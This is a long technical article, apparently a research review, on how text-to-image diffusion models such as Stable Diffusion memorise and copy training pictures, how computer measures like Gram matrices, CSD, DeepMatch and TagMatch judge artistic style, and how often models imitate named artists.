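Of the 109 pictures Nasr and colleagues recovered, 58% are photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. Another 17% show products for sale, 14% are logos or posters, and about 11% are other art and graphics. The paper does not break down this last group, so at most about twelve of the pictures are an individual artist's work, unless some of the posters also count. Roughly a third of the 109 carry an explicit notice that restricts reuse.

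Famous paintings are the main exception. Somepalli and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for Hokusai's *Great Wave*, then removed words from the prompt until little more than "painting" and "wave" remained. Every result still had a wave shaped like Hokusai's.

Most template copies are of shop pictures. The model repeats the shirt, the room or the person wearing the shirt, but not the design, which changes from one shop picture to the next. This matters to artists, many of whom sell their designs on shirts and phone cases. Yarkoni and colleagues generated pictures of real people who had posed for online shops, using prompts as bland as "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt". A user would have no reason to suspect that the face belonged to a real person.

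Few working artists appear in these results, partly because of the method. Nasr's team and Webster tried only heavily duplicated pictures, so their lists would not have included an illustrator with 200 pictures online, each posted once or twice. The nearest test of such pictures is the 10,000 outliers, none of which Stable Diffusion reproduced. That result is encouraging, but most illustrations are not outliers, which are by definition unlike other pictures.

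### Copying follows repetition

Nearly all the pictures that Nasr and colleagues recovered had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Even 100 copies make up only about one in a million training pictures. The team warn that their search exaggerates the link between duplication and recovery, because it began with the most duplicated pictures.

Somepalli and colleagues found the same tendency without selecting for it. In the subset they searched, a random picture occurred 11.6 times on average, while pictures that an output matched with a score above 0.5 occurred 34.1 times. When they took the closest match for every output, however weak, the average was only 3.1. Most of those matches are presumably lookalikes that the model did not copy, so how often they were duplicated has little to do with copying.

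Stable Diffusion never reproduces most repeated pictures, though. According to Webster, almost a third of the 2 billion pictures used to train version 1 are near-duplicates of others, yet he and Nasr's team each found little more than a hundred copies. Webster found that the copied pictures were more likely to have had the same caption each time. In template pictures, the carpet or design changes while the rest of the picture recurs, so they are not highly duplicated in the usual sense.

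Van Gogh shows how much the caption matters. Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023), in *Memory Triggers*, searched a LAION collection of 400 million pairs for captions containing his name and grouped the pictures that were nearly identical. The largest group, of *The Starry Night*, had more than 3,000 pictures. They then generated 500 pictures from each of several prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted how many resembled the original:

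| Prompt | Share resembling *The Starry Night* |
|---|---|
| "Van Gogh starry night" | 65% |
| Starry-eyed robots painting Van Gogh masterpieces at night | 19% |
| "Under this starry night, my rubber wader plotted world domination" | 36% |

The team set the cut-off for this painting by hand, and some of these outputs may share its general look without repeating its composition. Still, the wader prompt does not mention Van Gogh.

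The same thing happened with his painting of almond blossom, but not with his sunflowers, although the data contain more than 1,700 near-identical pictures of those too. Naseh and colleagues attribute the difference to what other pictures have the same words in their captions. About 52% of the pictures with both "almond" and "blossoming" in the caption belong to groups of near-identical pictures of Van Gogh's painting. For "sunflowers", the figure is 2%, since many people photograph sunflowers. Reproduction apparently depends on how reliably a phrase goes with one picture, as well as on how often the picture occurs.

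Models can also copy pictures that aren't repeated in the training data. When Somepalli and colleagues trained small models on 300 or 3,000 celebrity photographs, the models copied blatantly, though collections of that size are unlikely to contain many duplicates. With the full collection of 30,000, the closest matches were similar but no longer the same.

If repetition encourages copying, then removing repeated images from the training data (deduplication) should reduce it. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 did this. When Webster ran his search on version 2, using candidate captions he had selected with version 1, the exact copies fell from 71 to 4. (He writes that he found none, but his table lists 4.) Template copies fell less, from 45 to 21, as one would expect if a different carpet is enough to get a picture past the duplicate filter.

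The drop between versions can't all be credited to deduplication, because version 2 also had a new text encoder. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, trace much of the copying in version 1.4 to how the old encoder pads short prompts. They report that exact copying largely disappears in version 2.1, which pads them differently.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, provides a cleaner comparison. The model's developers trained small models on the data before and after deduplication and tested both with the procedure from Nasr's team, again generating 500 pictures for each of 350,000 captions. Deduplication cut the number of probable copies to a fifth.

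### Newer models

Models built on older versions of Stable Diffusion still copy some of the same training pictures. Majhi and Bagchi tested 61 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1 was already suspected of memorizing. Using a statistical test that allows for chance resemblance, they confirmed 36 in version 1.4, 35 in version 1.5 and 30 in Realistic Vision 5.1, a version that other developers had trained further to produce more photographic pictures. Of those 30, 29 were also among the 36 confirmed in version 1.4, so the extra training had not removed them.

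Few measurements exist for models trained from scratch since then. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, gave Stable Diffusion 3 the 500 captions that Webster had released as likely to trigger copies in version 1. Only 39 (7.8%) led to outputs that scored above 0.3 on SSCD, a threshold well below the usual 0.5.

This shows that Stable Diffusion 3 has mostly not memorized the pictures that version 1 memorized, but it may have memorized others. Because its training data are different, finding any would take a new search, starting with the pictures repeated most often in those data. Kim and No wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, a family of models from Black Forest Labs, for memorization. There also seems to be no comparable extraction count for SDXL, Stability AI's main model of 2023.

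Yarkoni and colleagues tested their product phrases on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX schnell and Midjourney 6.1. All three still produced some template copies, though fewer than older models did, but the team doesn't report how often. Stable Diffusion 3.5 often copied only a small part of the original picture. For example, a prompt for a round beach towel no longer reproduced the whole shop photograph, but the image still included a person in the same pose.

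Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*, report a copy rate of 7.4% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, about four times what Somepalli's team found in version 1.4, but this rate mostly measures something other than the reproduction of a particular picture. Their detector also flags what they call style copies, which share a training picture's overall look but show different objects. Only about 25 of the roughly 225 copied pairs in their test collection were near-duplicates because, they explain, such copies are rare and hard to get from modern models.

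Closed models are even harder to check. Webster typed about 100 of his prompts into Midjourney 4 by hand and found 15 copies of various kinds, all of pictures he could look up in LAION. Midjourney has not disclosed its training data, so he could not search for copies of anything else. Even Nasr's team, several of whom worked at Google, could not publish the pictures they recovered from Imagen, because its training set is not public.

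The technique in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* finds possible copies without captions or training data, but it requires the trained model, which the makers of closed generators don't release. Outsiders can still show that such a generator has copied a picture if they recognise the result or find the original online, but they cannot work out how often this happens.

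## How can a computer judge whether a picture is in an artist's style?

To recognise Van Gogh's style, a program has to detect what pictures in that style have in common, whether they show a wheat field, a pair of old boots or a dog on a kitchen chair. Researchers usually train networks to do this using works labelled with their artists' names. In a test with paintings by more than 1,100 artists, the best-known of these networks picked another work by the same artist as the closest match about 65% of the time. Most of its mistakes were matches between painters of the same movement, and some of its success probably came from recognising the subjects an artist tended to paint.

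### Gram matrices

In 2015, Leon Gatys and colleagues introduced an early method for style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a given painting. Their method starts with a network that recognises objects in photographs, usually VGG. Each layer has many channels, and each channel records how strongly some small pattern appears at each position in the picture. One channel might respond to diagonal strokes and another to yellow, though real channels are rarely this simple.

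A Gram matrix is a table with an entry for every pair of channels in a layer:

G(i, j) = sum over all positions of (channel i × channel j)

An entry in the matrix is large if the two patterns tend to appear in the same places. Suppose a picture has four positions, and the stroke channel and the yellow channel are both (1, 1, 0, 0). Their entry is 1×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 + 0×0 = 2. If the painter moves the yellow strokes so that both channels are (0, 1, 0, 1), the entry is still 2, because the matrix records that the strokes are yellow but not where they are. If only the yellow moves, to the bare canvas at (0, 0, 1, 1), the entry drops to 0.

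To compare two pictures, a program subtracts one picture's matrix from the other's, squares the differences and adds them up, usually averaging over several layers. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) uses this distance to measure changes in colour, texture and local brushwork. The distance captures little about composition, because the matrices don't record where features appear in the picture.

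A Gram matrix still keeps some information about a picture's subject. VGG learned to recognise objects, so some of its channels respond to things like eyes or windows. *MegaStyle* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists Gram matrices among several measures that depend too much on what a picture shows.

### How CSD learns from captions

Many recent studies score style with Contrastive Style Descriptors, or CSD. Somepalli and colleagues built this network on the idea that artists' names in captions can serve as style labels.

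The researchers started with 12 million LAION pictures that a program had rated as attractive. They searched the captions for about 5,600 names of artists, movements and media, taken from a list based on typical Stable Diffusion prompts. They dropped any name that matched more than 100,000 pictures, because these were words like "photograph" that don't point to a distinct style. That left about a million pictures and 3,840 tags. They then removed duplicates with the copy detector SSCD and gave each remaining picture the tags of its deleted copies, which left 511,921 pictures.

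The labels are rough. Some captions leave out the artist, and "Van Gogh" and "Vincent Van Gogh" ended up as two different styles.

CSD starts as a copy of CLIP's image network, and the team trained it further with two objectives. One uses the tags. The program takes a batch of pictures and adjusts the network so that pictures with a tag in common get similar embeddings. In simplified form, the loss for one picture and one match is

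loss = −ln( e^(s/0.1) / sum of e^(s′/0.1) )

Here s is the cosine similarity to the match, and the sum runs over the similarities s′ to all the other pictures in the batch, including the match. Suppose there are three other pictures, the match with a similarity of 0.8 and two unrelated ones with 0.6 and 0.2. The loss is then 0.13. If the match has 0.6 instead and the unrelated pictures have 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is 2.13, and the program changes the network more.

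The other objective needs no tags. The program makes two altered versions of the same picture and adjusts the network to give them similar embeddings. Somepalli's team used only flips, rotation and resizing, which change the layout but leave the colours and texture largely intact. SSCD's training also included blurring and colour changes.

A smaller version of the network matched paintings to their painters more accurately than CLIP only when it was trained with both objectives. It got 56.2% right with both, 51.8% with tags alone and 49.1% with altered pictures alone, while CLIP without any extra training got 52.2%.

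### Scoring a picture against an artist

CSD scores a picture by comparing its embedding with the average embedding of an artist's paintings. Somepalli's team called this average the artist's prototype. CSD embeddings have 768 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose an artist has two works, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their average is (0.9, 0.3), which has a length of 0.949. Dividing by this length gives a prototype of length 1, at (0.949, 0.316). If a generated picture has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), its score is

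0.6 × 0.949 + 0.8 × 0.316 ≈ 0.82

The team suggests treating a style as absent if the score is below 0.5 and present if it is above 0.8. This picture would pass by that standard, although it is much closer to one of the works (0.96) than to the other (0.60).

Without the division, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78, and the picture no longer passes. This score is also the plain average of 0.96 and 0.60. The CSD paper describes averaging the embeddings but doesn't mention rescaling the average. Frochte reports that later evaluations generally use the plain average of the similarities.

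Scores from a plain average and a rescaled prototype differ more for artists whose works vary more. Frochte compared 20 works by the Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan with one another and found a median similarity of 0.29. A new picture that resembled Levitan's works as closely as they resemble each other would score about 0.29 with the plain average and roughly 0.51 with the rescaled prototype. Under the suggested interpretation of these scores, a typical genuine Levitan would be judged to lack Levitan's style by the first method and would narrowly avoid that judgment by the second. The median for the Francisco Goya etchings in Frochte's collection is 0.75, so the same cut-off is much harder to reach for Levitan than for Goya.

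### Matching paintings to painters

Somepalli's team tested CSD on about 80,000 works by 1,119 artists from WikiArt, an online collection. They set aside 16,006 works as queries and had each network find the most similar works among the other 64,090. A match was correct if it was by the same artist as the query. Random guessing would succeed about 0.09% of the time.

| Network | What it learned from | Closest match is by the same artist | At least one of the ten closest is |
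|---|---|---|---|
| CSD | Style tags and altered pictures, starting from CLIP | 64.6% | 85.7% |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 59.4% | 82.9% |
| DINO | Pictures without labels | 46.9% | 71.0% |
| SSCD | Altered copies of pictures | 36.0% | 62.1% |
| VGG with Gram matrices | Photographs of objects | 25.9% | 52.7% |

CSD started as CLIP and outscores it by only about five percentage points, so most of its ability comes from CLIP. CLIP learned from captions, and many captions of paintings name the painter. The CSD and CLIP networks in the table are also larger than the DINO network, which accounts for some of their lead over it. The low score for Gram matrices may partly understate the method's ability, since the team used only VGG's last layer.

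CSD wasn't trained on WikiArt, but LAION surely includes work by many of the same painters, and probably some of the same paintings. CSD might score lower on an illustrator whose work wasn't in its training data.

A copy detector such as SSCD is a poor judge of style. It finds the right artist far less often than CSD does, though still about 400 times as often as chance. Much of that success probably comes from artists who painted similar scenes more than once.

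Most of CSD's mistakes stay within one art movement. It regularly confuses Claude Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, who also painted Impressionist landscapes, and mixes up the Cubists Pablo Picasso and Georges Braque. Frochte suggests that the training may encourage this, because two pictures count as a match if they share any tag. If a Monet and a Sisley are both tagged "impressionism", training moves their embeddings closer together.

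Frochte compares how similar an artist's works are to one another with how similar they are to the works of the closest rival:

gap = median similarity among the artist's own works − highest median similarity to another artist's works

For Levitan, the rival is Ivan Shishkin, who also painted Russian forests but with more botanical precision. The gap is 0.289 − 0.319 = −0.030, so Levitan's paintings are typically closer to Shishkin's than to each other. Frochte then scored 24 genuine works by Levitan and three other artists with negative gaps, comparing each work with 89 artists. CSD ranked the true artist first for only 2 of the 24, compared with 23 of 24 for four artists with large positive gaps. So if a generated "Levitan" scores highest for Shishkin, the error may come from CSD rather than the generator.

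People find the task hard too. Somepalli's team asked 30 volunteers without relevant training to pick which of four artworks was by the same artist as a given one. The volunteers did worse than every network in the comparison except SSCD, and CSD did best.

The study shows that CSD is better than untrained people at working out who made a picture. This doesn't establish that it judges style better than they do, because the right answer was always the work by the same artist. A volunteer who chose a picture by someone else got no credit, even if its colours and brushwork were more similar. The study did not include art historians, who might have done much better.

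### DeepMatch and TagMatch

Moayeri and colleagues built two tools that choose which artist's style a picture matches, whereas CSD measures how close the picture is to one artist's style. They wanted tools that an artist could use as evidence in court. They collected about 91,000 works from WikiArt by 372 artists, each with at least 100 works.

DeepMatch feeds a picture's CLIP embedding into a small classifier trained on 80% of the works. The classifier identified the right artist for 72.8% of the remaining works. When its predictions for each artist's remaining works were combined, with at least half required to agree, it correctly identified 89.3% of the artists.

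Voting helps less than it could because some artists are much harder to recognise than others. Jamie Wyeth's paintings, for example, look very much like those of his father, Andrew. If every artist were equally recognisable, with 20 works and a 72.8% chance of getting each one right, at least half the votes would be correct about 99% of the time, which is higher than the actual figure.

DeepMatch can only choose from the artists on its list. If only one of them paints in dots, the classifier may attribute any dotted picture to him. Moayeri's team tested a version of this problem by removing the artist most similar to each artist on the list, retraining the classifier and giving it the removed artist's works. In only three cases, the classifier assigned at least half of those works to the similar artist still on the list. This suggests the problem is uncommon among these 372 artists, but a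 contemporary illustrator may closely resemble many artists who aren't on WikiArt.

The team also compared how well DeepMatch, CSD and CLIP find works by the same artist. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen work by the right artist ranks above a randomly chosen work by someone else. DeepMatch averaged 0.979, CSD 0.891 and CLIP 0.861. But DeepMatch had a large advantage because it was trained on exactly these artists, and the works it had to find were its own training pictures.

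A tool's accuracy on real paintings may be a poor guide to its accuracy on generated pictures. When Moayeri's team had CLIP pick the artist's name that best fitted each picture, it did poorly on real art but well on generated art. They suspect this is because developers often tune generators to score well on CLIP.

TagMatch is less accurate than DeepMatch, but it gives reasons that a judge could check. It uses 260 descriptive tags, such as "swirling lines", "impasto technique" and "muted color palette", which the team compiled with the help of two chatbots and then edited. The tags fall into groups, such as colours, shapes and textures. For each picture, CLIP measures the similarity to every tag, and the program converts this into a score within the group:

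z = (similarity to the tag − average similarity for the group) / standard deviation for the group

The picture gets the tag if z is above 1.75. Comparing tags only within their group matters because CLIP tends to give higher similarities for simple things like colours than for brushwork. With a single cut-off for all tags, pictures would get mostly the simple ones.

A picture has about six tags on average. No single tag identifies an artist, so the program looks for combinations of tags that appear in at least three of the artist's works. For instance, about 40% of the artists often use simple colours, but only 15% combine them with an Impressionist style. Adding more tags to a combination eventually narrows it to one artist.

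To identify the artist behind a new set of pictures, TagMatch finds the tag combinations that the set shares with each artist it knows. It scores each combination by adding the number of artists who use it to the difference between how often it appears in that artist's works and in the new pictures. If two artists use a combination, and it appears in 30% of one artist's works and 20% of the new pictures, that artist's score for it is 2 + 0.1 = 2.1. TagMatch then averages the scores of each artist's ten rarest shared combinations and picks the artist with the lowest average. It ranked the right artist first 61.6% of the time and in the top five 82.5% of the time. These figures are for whole sets of pictures, so they should be compared with DeepMatch's 89.3%.

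Some combinations of tags will be unique to one artist by luck, because there are almost 2.9 million ways to choose three tags from 260. TagMatch can identify artists from works it hasn't used before, which is better evidence that the combinations reflect style, since lucky ones would seldom recur in those works.

People also disagree about whether the tags are correct. For each of 1,000 pictures, the team asked three online workers whether one of its tags fit. A majority rejected the tag in 17% of cases, and all three workers gave the same answer in only 51%.

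### When subject matter passes for style

All these tests treat pictures by the same artist as pictures in the same style. Artists return to favourite subjects, though, and Monet painted his water-lily pond repeatedly. A network could match two of those paintings because both show water lilies, without detecting anything about how he handled paint. Somepalli and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of style is based entirely on who made a picture, and call it "certainly not a golden truth".

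One test of CSD does limit the influence of subject matter. It uses DomainNet, which includes photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, and the query pictures showed different kinds of things from the pictures being searched. CSD found a match of the right type 78.3% of the time, compared with 74.0% for CLIP and 67.6% for SSCD. But telling a sketch from a photograph is much easier than telling Monet from Sisley, so this is weak evidence of how well these models distinguish individual artists.

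Frochte's results suggest that CSD relies partly on subject to tell individual artists apart. Among 99 WikiArt artists with enough portraits, 10 had a negative gap when the comparison used all their works, and 17 did when it used only their portraits, which held the subject roughly constant.

Matching generated pictures to an artist also becomes less reliable when the prompt specifies a subject. Somepalli's team gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 prompts that named an artist, then checked whether the closest match in their training collection had the same artist's name in its caption. With no subject in the prompt, CSD succeeded for 24.5% of the pictures and CLIP for 22.3%. When the prompt asked for a dog, these figures fell to 4.9% and 2.3%. CSD's success rate fell by a factor of five and CLIP's by almost ten, as expected if CSD depends less on subject. It is unclear how much of CSD's drop comes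 from CSD itself, because Stable Diffusion may also be worse at imitating artists when the prompt asks for a subject they rarely painted.

Technique can also skew CSD's scores. In Frochte's collection, two works by the same artist had an average similarity of 0.50 if both used the same technique, such as oil painting or etching, and 0.37 if they didn't. Goya's works in the collection were all etchings. When Frochte generated 18 etchings of Goya's subjects without naming him in the prompts, CSD ranked Goya first for every one. A picture may therefore score high for Goya mostly because it looks like an etching.

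DeepMatch has no protection against any of this, because its training rewards whatever helps identify the artist. TagMatch has the same weakness, but anyone reading its result can see whether a match depends on tags such as "boats", "angels", "farm animals" and "living room".

Whether a picture's subject should count as part of the style depends on the purpose. An illustrator known for dragons may well regard them as part of her style. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned her way of drawing should ask it for something she never drew, such as a tractor, so that a high score can't be due to the dragons.

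### Newer measures

Gao and colleagues tackle the subject problem by changing the training pictures. They argue that artists' names are too coarse as labels, since even Van Gogh's works from the same period can look quite different. They had one AI model write 170,000 descriptions of styles, leaving out what the pictures showed, and 400,000 descriptions of subjects. The image generator Qwen-Image then combined these into 1.4 million pictures, about eight per style. Two pictures count as a match only if they come from the same style description, and their subjects normally differ, so recognising the subject helps little.

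They report that a network trained on these pictures measures style similarity better than earlier networks, including CSD. However, it learned styles as Qwen-Image renders them from written descriptions, and the team admit that such descriptions lose some stylistic detail. The lost detail might be what distinguishes two painters of the same school. The network also compares the looks of two pictures, so deciding whether a look belongs to a particular artist still requires comparing it with the artist's body of work.

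Kumar, Mu and Vasconcelos (2025), in *IntroStyle*, judge style using the features that a diffusion model computes internally, with no additional training. They report that this method beat existing ones by a wide margin on WikiArt and DomainNet. They also built a test collection, ArtSplit, to vary style while keeping the subject fixed, and found that their method's matches followed style more than subject. This is the most direct answer to the objection that a computer may be matching subject rather than style, although a judge built from a diffusion model could share some blind spots with the generators it assesses.

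Frochte keeps CSD and corrects its scores. Some artists, like Goya, have works so similar to one another that they also lie close to many other artists' works. The correction subtracts this general closeness:

corrected score = 2 × average similarity to the artist's works − closeness of the picture − average closeness of the artist's works

"Closeness" here means the average similarity to the 15 nearest works in the whole collection. Suppose a picture has an average similarity of 0.50 to Goya's works and 0.45 to those of the French illustrator Gustave Doré, and its own closeness is 0.50. If Goya's works have an average closeness of 0.75 and Doré's 0.45, the corrected scores are −0.25 for Goya and −0.05 for Doré, so Doré now comes first. (These numbers are invented.)

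When Frochte scored works against an artist's whole set, the correction reduced the number of artists with a negative gap from 12 to 4 out of 89. Levitan's gap rose from −0.029 to 0.001, though Shishkin remained his closest rival. In tests of whether two works were by the same artist, the correction helped most when the different-artist pairs came from close rivals, but even then the AUROC rose only from 0.709 to 0.737. CLIP and two other general-purpose networks were similarly poor at separating artists of the same tradition, but Frochte did not test the networks from *MegaStyle* or *IntroStyle*.

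Frochte recommends comparing pictures with works that use the same technique but show varied subjects, and reporting separately any artists whose work the score can't distinguish from another artist's.

Another approach gives up on fixed cut-offs. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, study alterations that artists make to their pictures to prevent imitation. They still use CSD, alongside a network that learned to classify artworks by artist and period, but they measure each result against two reference points:

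protection score = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₁ − S₀)

S₀, S₁ and S₂ measure how similar a model's pictures are to the artwork. S₀ is the similarity before any extra training on the artwork, S₁ is the similarity after fine-tuning on the original, and S₂ is the similarity after fine-tuning on the altered version. If these are 0.30, 0.70 and 0.40, fine-tuning on the original raises the similarity by 0.40, and the alteration prevents 0.30 of that gain, so the score is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Dividing by the gain adjusts for the fact that some artworks are closer than others to what the model already produces.

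Kang's team also had five people set the thresholds. They looked at examples and chose the score at which about half the pictures had lost the artwork's style or were too distorted to use. Their choices for CSD ranged from 0.35 to 0.60, with a median of 0.40. The median for the other network was 0.50.

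## How often does Stable Diffusion imitate a named artist?

Stable Diffusion imitates named artists far more often than it copies their pictures, but estimates of how often it imitates them vary widely. In one study, a program matched 81% of the model's imitations of 70 living artists to the right artist. In another, a different program recognised at least half of the imitations for only about 20% of 372 artists. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two teams judged the pictures. Newer models respond strongly to some artists' names and barely to others.

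### Few copies, but the style throughout

In the Van Gogh test by Moayeri and colleagues, still the clearest comparison of copying and imitation, Stable Diffusion 2 produced few near-duplicates but a consistent style. Each of the 1,500 prompts combined the title of a work with "by Vincent Van Gogh", which is close to requesting a copy. The team compared each output with the work named in the prompt, using embeddings from DINO, a general-purpose image network. The vast majority of pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.75.

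The test may have missed some copies. Van Gogh painted dozens of self-portraits, for example, and if the model was prompted with the title of one but copied another, comparing the output with only the first might not reveal the copy. The team also judged the style by eye. In their larger survey, described below, a classifier matched imitations to the right artist more than 75% of the time for 16 artists, including Van Gogh.

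### Seventy living artists

Casper and colleagues chose 70 artists whom imitation could harm. All of them are alive, publish or sell their work, are on Instagram, DeviantArt and ArtStation, and have more than 100 pictures in LAION. The researchers had Stable Diffusion 1.5 make a picture for each artist from the prompt "Artwork from" plus the artist's name, and ran the experiment ten times.

CLIP then chose the best of 73 labels for each picture. Seventy of the labels were the prompts themselves. The other three were "Artwork", "Digital Artwork" and "Artwork from the public domain", which gave CLIP a way to classify a picture as generic. It chose the right artist 81.0% of the time, while random guessing would succeed 1.4% of the time. When the team replaced the artists with 70 randomly generated names, CLIP matched six of them, or 8.6%. (Perhaps some of these names suggested a country or a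 period that showed in the picture.)

A second experiment compared the imitations with real art. The team took the top Google Images result for each artist and used CLIP to test whether it was closer to the 10 imitations of that artist than to the 690 imitations of the other artists. The difference was statistically significant for 63 of the 70 artists.

However, about 16 of the 70 comparisons were also significant when the team paired the real works with artists at random. A sound test, corrected for the number of comparisons as this one was, should find almost none. This is probably because the ten imitations of each artist resemble each other, so they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. If a forest scene is close to one imitation of a forest painter, it is probably close to all ten. The result for the right artists is still much better than for random ones, but the individual tests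 find significance too often.

### 372 artists from WikiArt

Moayeri's team used DeepMatch, their classifier trained on real works by 372 artists. They generated imitations with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney, a model from PromptHero. Each prompt combined the title of a real work with the artist's name.

On average, 20.2% of the artists passed DeepMatch's usual test, which requires at least half of the generated pictures to match. When the test used real works, 89.3% passed, so the classifier's difficulty recognizing artists explains only a small part of the low figure.

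Recognition rates varied widely between artists. With each of the three models, DeepMatch recognised more than half of the artists in under 20% of the images imitating them. For 26% of the artists, the average recognition rate was below 5%. The 16 artists above 75% include Monet and Renoir, but also Jacek Yerka, a living painter who is much less famous.

The team also tested whether the models imitate an artist more closely than other human artists already do, using the versions of DeepMatch they had retrained without each artist's closest human rival. Whenever DeepMatch had recognised an artist in the imitations, the imitations matched that artist more strongly than the rival's works did. This makes these cases harder to explain as the shared look of a school of painting.

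### Why one survey found 81% and the other 20%

A third survey, by Somepalli and colleagues, measured how close each imitation came to the artist's style instead of choosing among artists. The three differ in almost every respect:

| | Casper and colleagues | Moayeri and colleagues | Somepalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion version | 1.5 | 1.4 and 2.0, plus OpenJourney | 2.1 |
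| Artists | 70, living, with over 100 pictures in LAION | 372, with at least 100 works on WikiArt | 96, mostly from WikiArt |
| Prompt | Name only | Title and name | Name only |
| Judge | CLIP, choosing among 73 text labels | DeepMatch, choosing among 372 artists | CSD, scoring similarity to the artist's average |
| Result | 81.0% of pictures matched | 20.2% of artists matched | Scores from roughly 0.4 to 0.9 |

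The 81% is a share of pictures and the 20% is a share of artists, but converting them to the same unit does not bring them together. In Casper's survey, the right artist was CLIP's most frequent answer for 69 of the 70 artists, so counting artists would raise 81% to almost 99%. Moayeri's team do not give an average share of pictures, but their other figures set a ceiling. Half of the artists scored at most 20%, about 30% scored between 20% and 50%, and about 20% scored higher. Even if every artist were at the top of their range, the average would be

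0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 45%

The number of possible answers probably isn't the main reason either. Choosing among 372 artists is harder than choosing among 73 labels, but when Casper's team repeated their experiment with the 250 artists who have the most pictures in LAION, CLIP still got 81.2% right.

Given that second group, a more plausible cause is how each team chose its artists. Both times, Casper's team picked artists with many pictures in the training data. Moayeri's team picked artists with many works on WikiArt, some of whom may hardly appear in LAION under their own names.

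How often the model imitates an artist also depends on the prompt. A prompt with only a name lets the model produce whatever it most strongly associates with that artist, while a title usually calls for a particular subject. Moayeri's team did not test names alone, but when they tried 120 prompts that combined an object, a place and an artist, such as "A bottle in forest in the style of Jeff Koons", the share of artists recognised fell from 20% to 8%.

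Casper's survey used CLIP to test whether each picture fitted its prompt, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 also processes the prompt with CLIP's text encoder. If CLIP had wrongly learned to associate an illustrator's name with foxes, the model might generate foxes when given her name, and CLIP would match them to her even if she had never drawn one. The random names don't rule this out, because CLIP has few associations with them, right or wrong. The experiment with real art is a better safeguard, since a real work by the illustrator would not look like the foxes.

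Moayeri's team explain the 81% in a similar way, citing their finding that CLIP matches artists' names to generated art better than to real art. CLIP and DeepMatch gave very different results for generated art, so the choice of classifier probably accounts for much of the gap between the surveys.

DeepMatch may also undercount imitations. It was trained only on real works, and when the team added layers to the classifier, it became worse at recognising generated art. The team suspects the larger versions fitted real pictures too closely. Some good imitations may therefore fail because they differ from scanned paintings in ways that have little to do with style.

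The exact percentages thus depend heavily on how imitation is judged, but the ranking of the artists does not. Moayeri's team built other classifiers on DINO and CSD embeddings, and mostly the same artists were easy for each classifier to recognise in generated art.

### Some artists are much easier to imitate

In Somepalli's survey of 96 artists, Stable Diffusion 2.1 imitated some artists better than others. The team prompted the model several times with "A painting in the style of" each artist and averaged the CSD scores. Leonid Afremov, who paints brightly coloured city scenes, and Georges Seurat scored high, and the imitations of their work looked right to the researchers. Ruan Jia and Greg Rutkowski, both contemporary fantasy artists, scored low, although version 1.4 could imitate their styles.

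A name-only prompt can also score highly when the model produces something closer to a copy than to a new work. With Gustav Klimt's name, version 2.1 produced *The Kiss* whatever the starting noise, and with Andy Warhol's it always produced a version of his *Marilyn Diptych*. The team attribute this to memorization of the training data. For these two artists, the name-only prompt mainly shows that the model has learned one famous picture by each, so testing style requires a different prompt.

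### New subjects

Somepalli's team also asked Stable Diffusion for particular subjects. Artists who scored high without a set subject generally also scored high for pictures of women, which suggests that the model could apply their styles to a given subject. Many of the artists painted women but few painted dogs, and in the team's search for closest matches, CSD found the right artist for 10.8% of the pictures of women, 6.4% of the houses and only 4.9% of the dogs.

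Occasionally the model drew the artist's usual subject instead of the requested one. When the team asked for a woman in the style of Thomas Kinkade, known for his glowing cottages, the model sometimes produced cottages, streams or gardens with no woman.

To find out why some styles carry over to new subjects better than others, the team took the artists who scored above 0.7 without a set subject and calculated

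drop = score without a set subject − score for dog pictures

They then compared this drop with how similar each artist's real paintings are to one another. Artists whose paintings are much alike tended to have larger drops, with a correlation of 0.568 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Fra Angelico, who painted mainly religious scenes, and Antoine Blanchard, who painted Paris streets, had similar paintings and large drops, while Pablo Picasso and Jean Arp had more varied paintings and smaller drops. The team conclude that a style is more likely to carry over if the artist painted diverse subjects.

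This hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. A correlation of 0.568 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the drop (0.568² ≈ 0.32), and the comparison covered only one subject, dogs. The team also measured diversity with CSD rather than by counting subjects, so Picasso may seem diverse because he changed his style several times.

Some of the correlation could come from the arithmetic. Unless the team rescaled each artist's average embedding, artists whose works vary more get lower scores, and so smaller drops. If an artist's works have an average similarity of 0.81 to one another, their average embedding has a length of about 0.9. For an artist whose works have an average similarity of 0.49, the length is about 0.7. A true drop of 0.20 would appear as 0.18 for the first artist and 0.14 for the second.

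*Investigating Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, the published version of the same paper by Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, leaves this analysis out of the main text.

### Longer prompts and second names

Somepalli and colleagues contradict themselves on whether longer prompts strengthen or weaken imitation. When discussing prompts written by real users, they say that noticeable style copying typically occurs only when the prompt is short and mentions things the artist often painted. In their conclusion, they say that complex prompts lead to more style copying than simple ones. The published version still contains both statements.

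Later measurements support the first statement. In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 1.95 million generated images using the names of 110 artists. Their simple prompts had the form "A picture of [subject] in the style of [artist]". For the complex prompts, they took Midjourney users' prompts and replaced the artist's name with each of the 110 names in turn.

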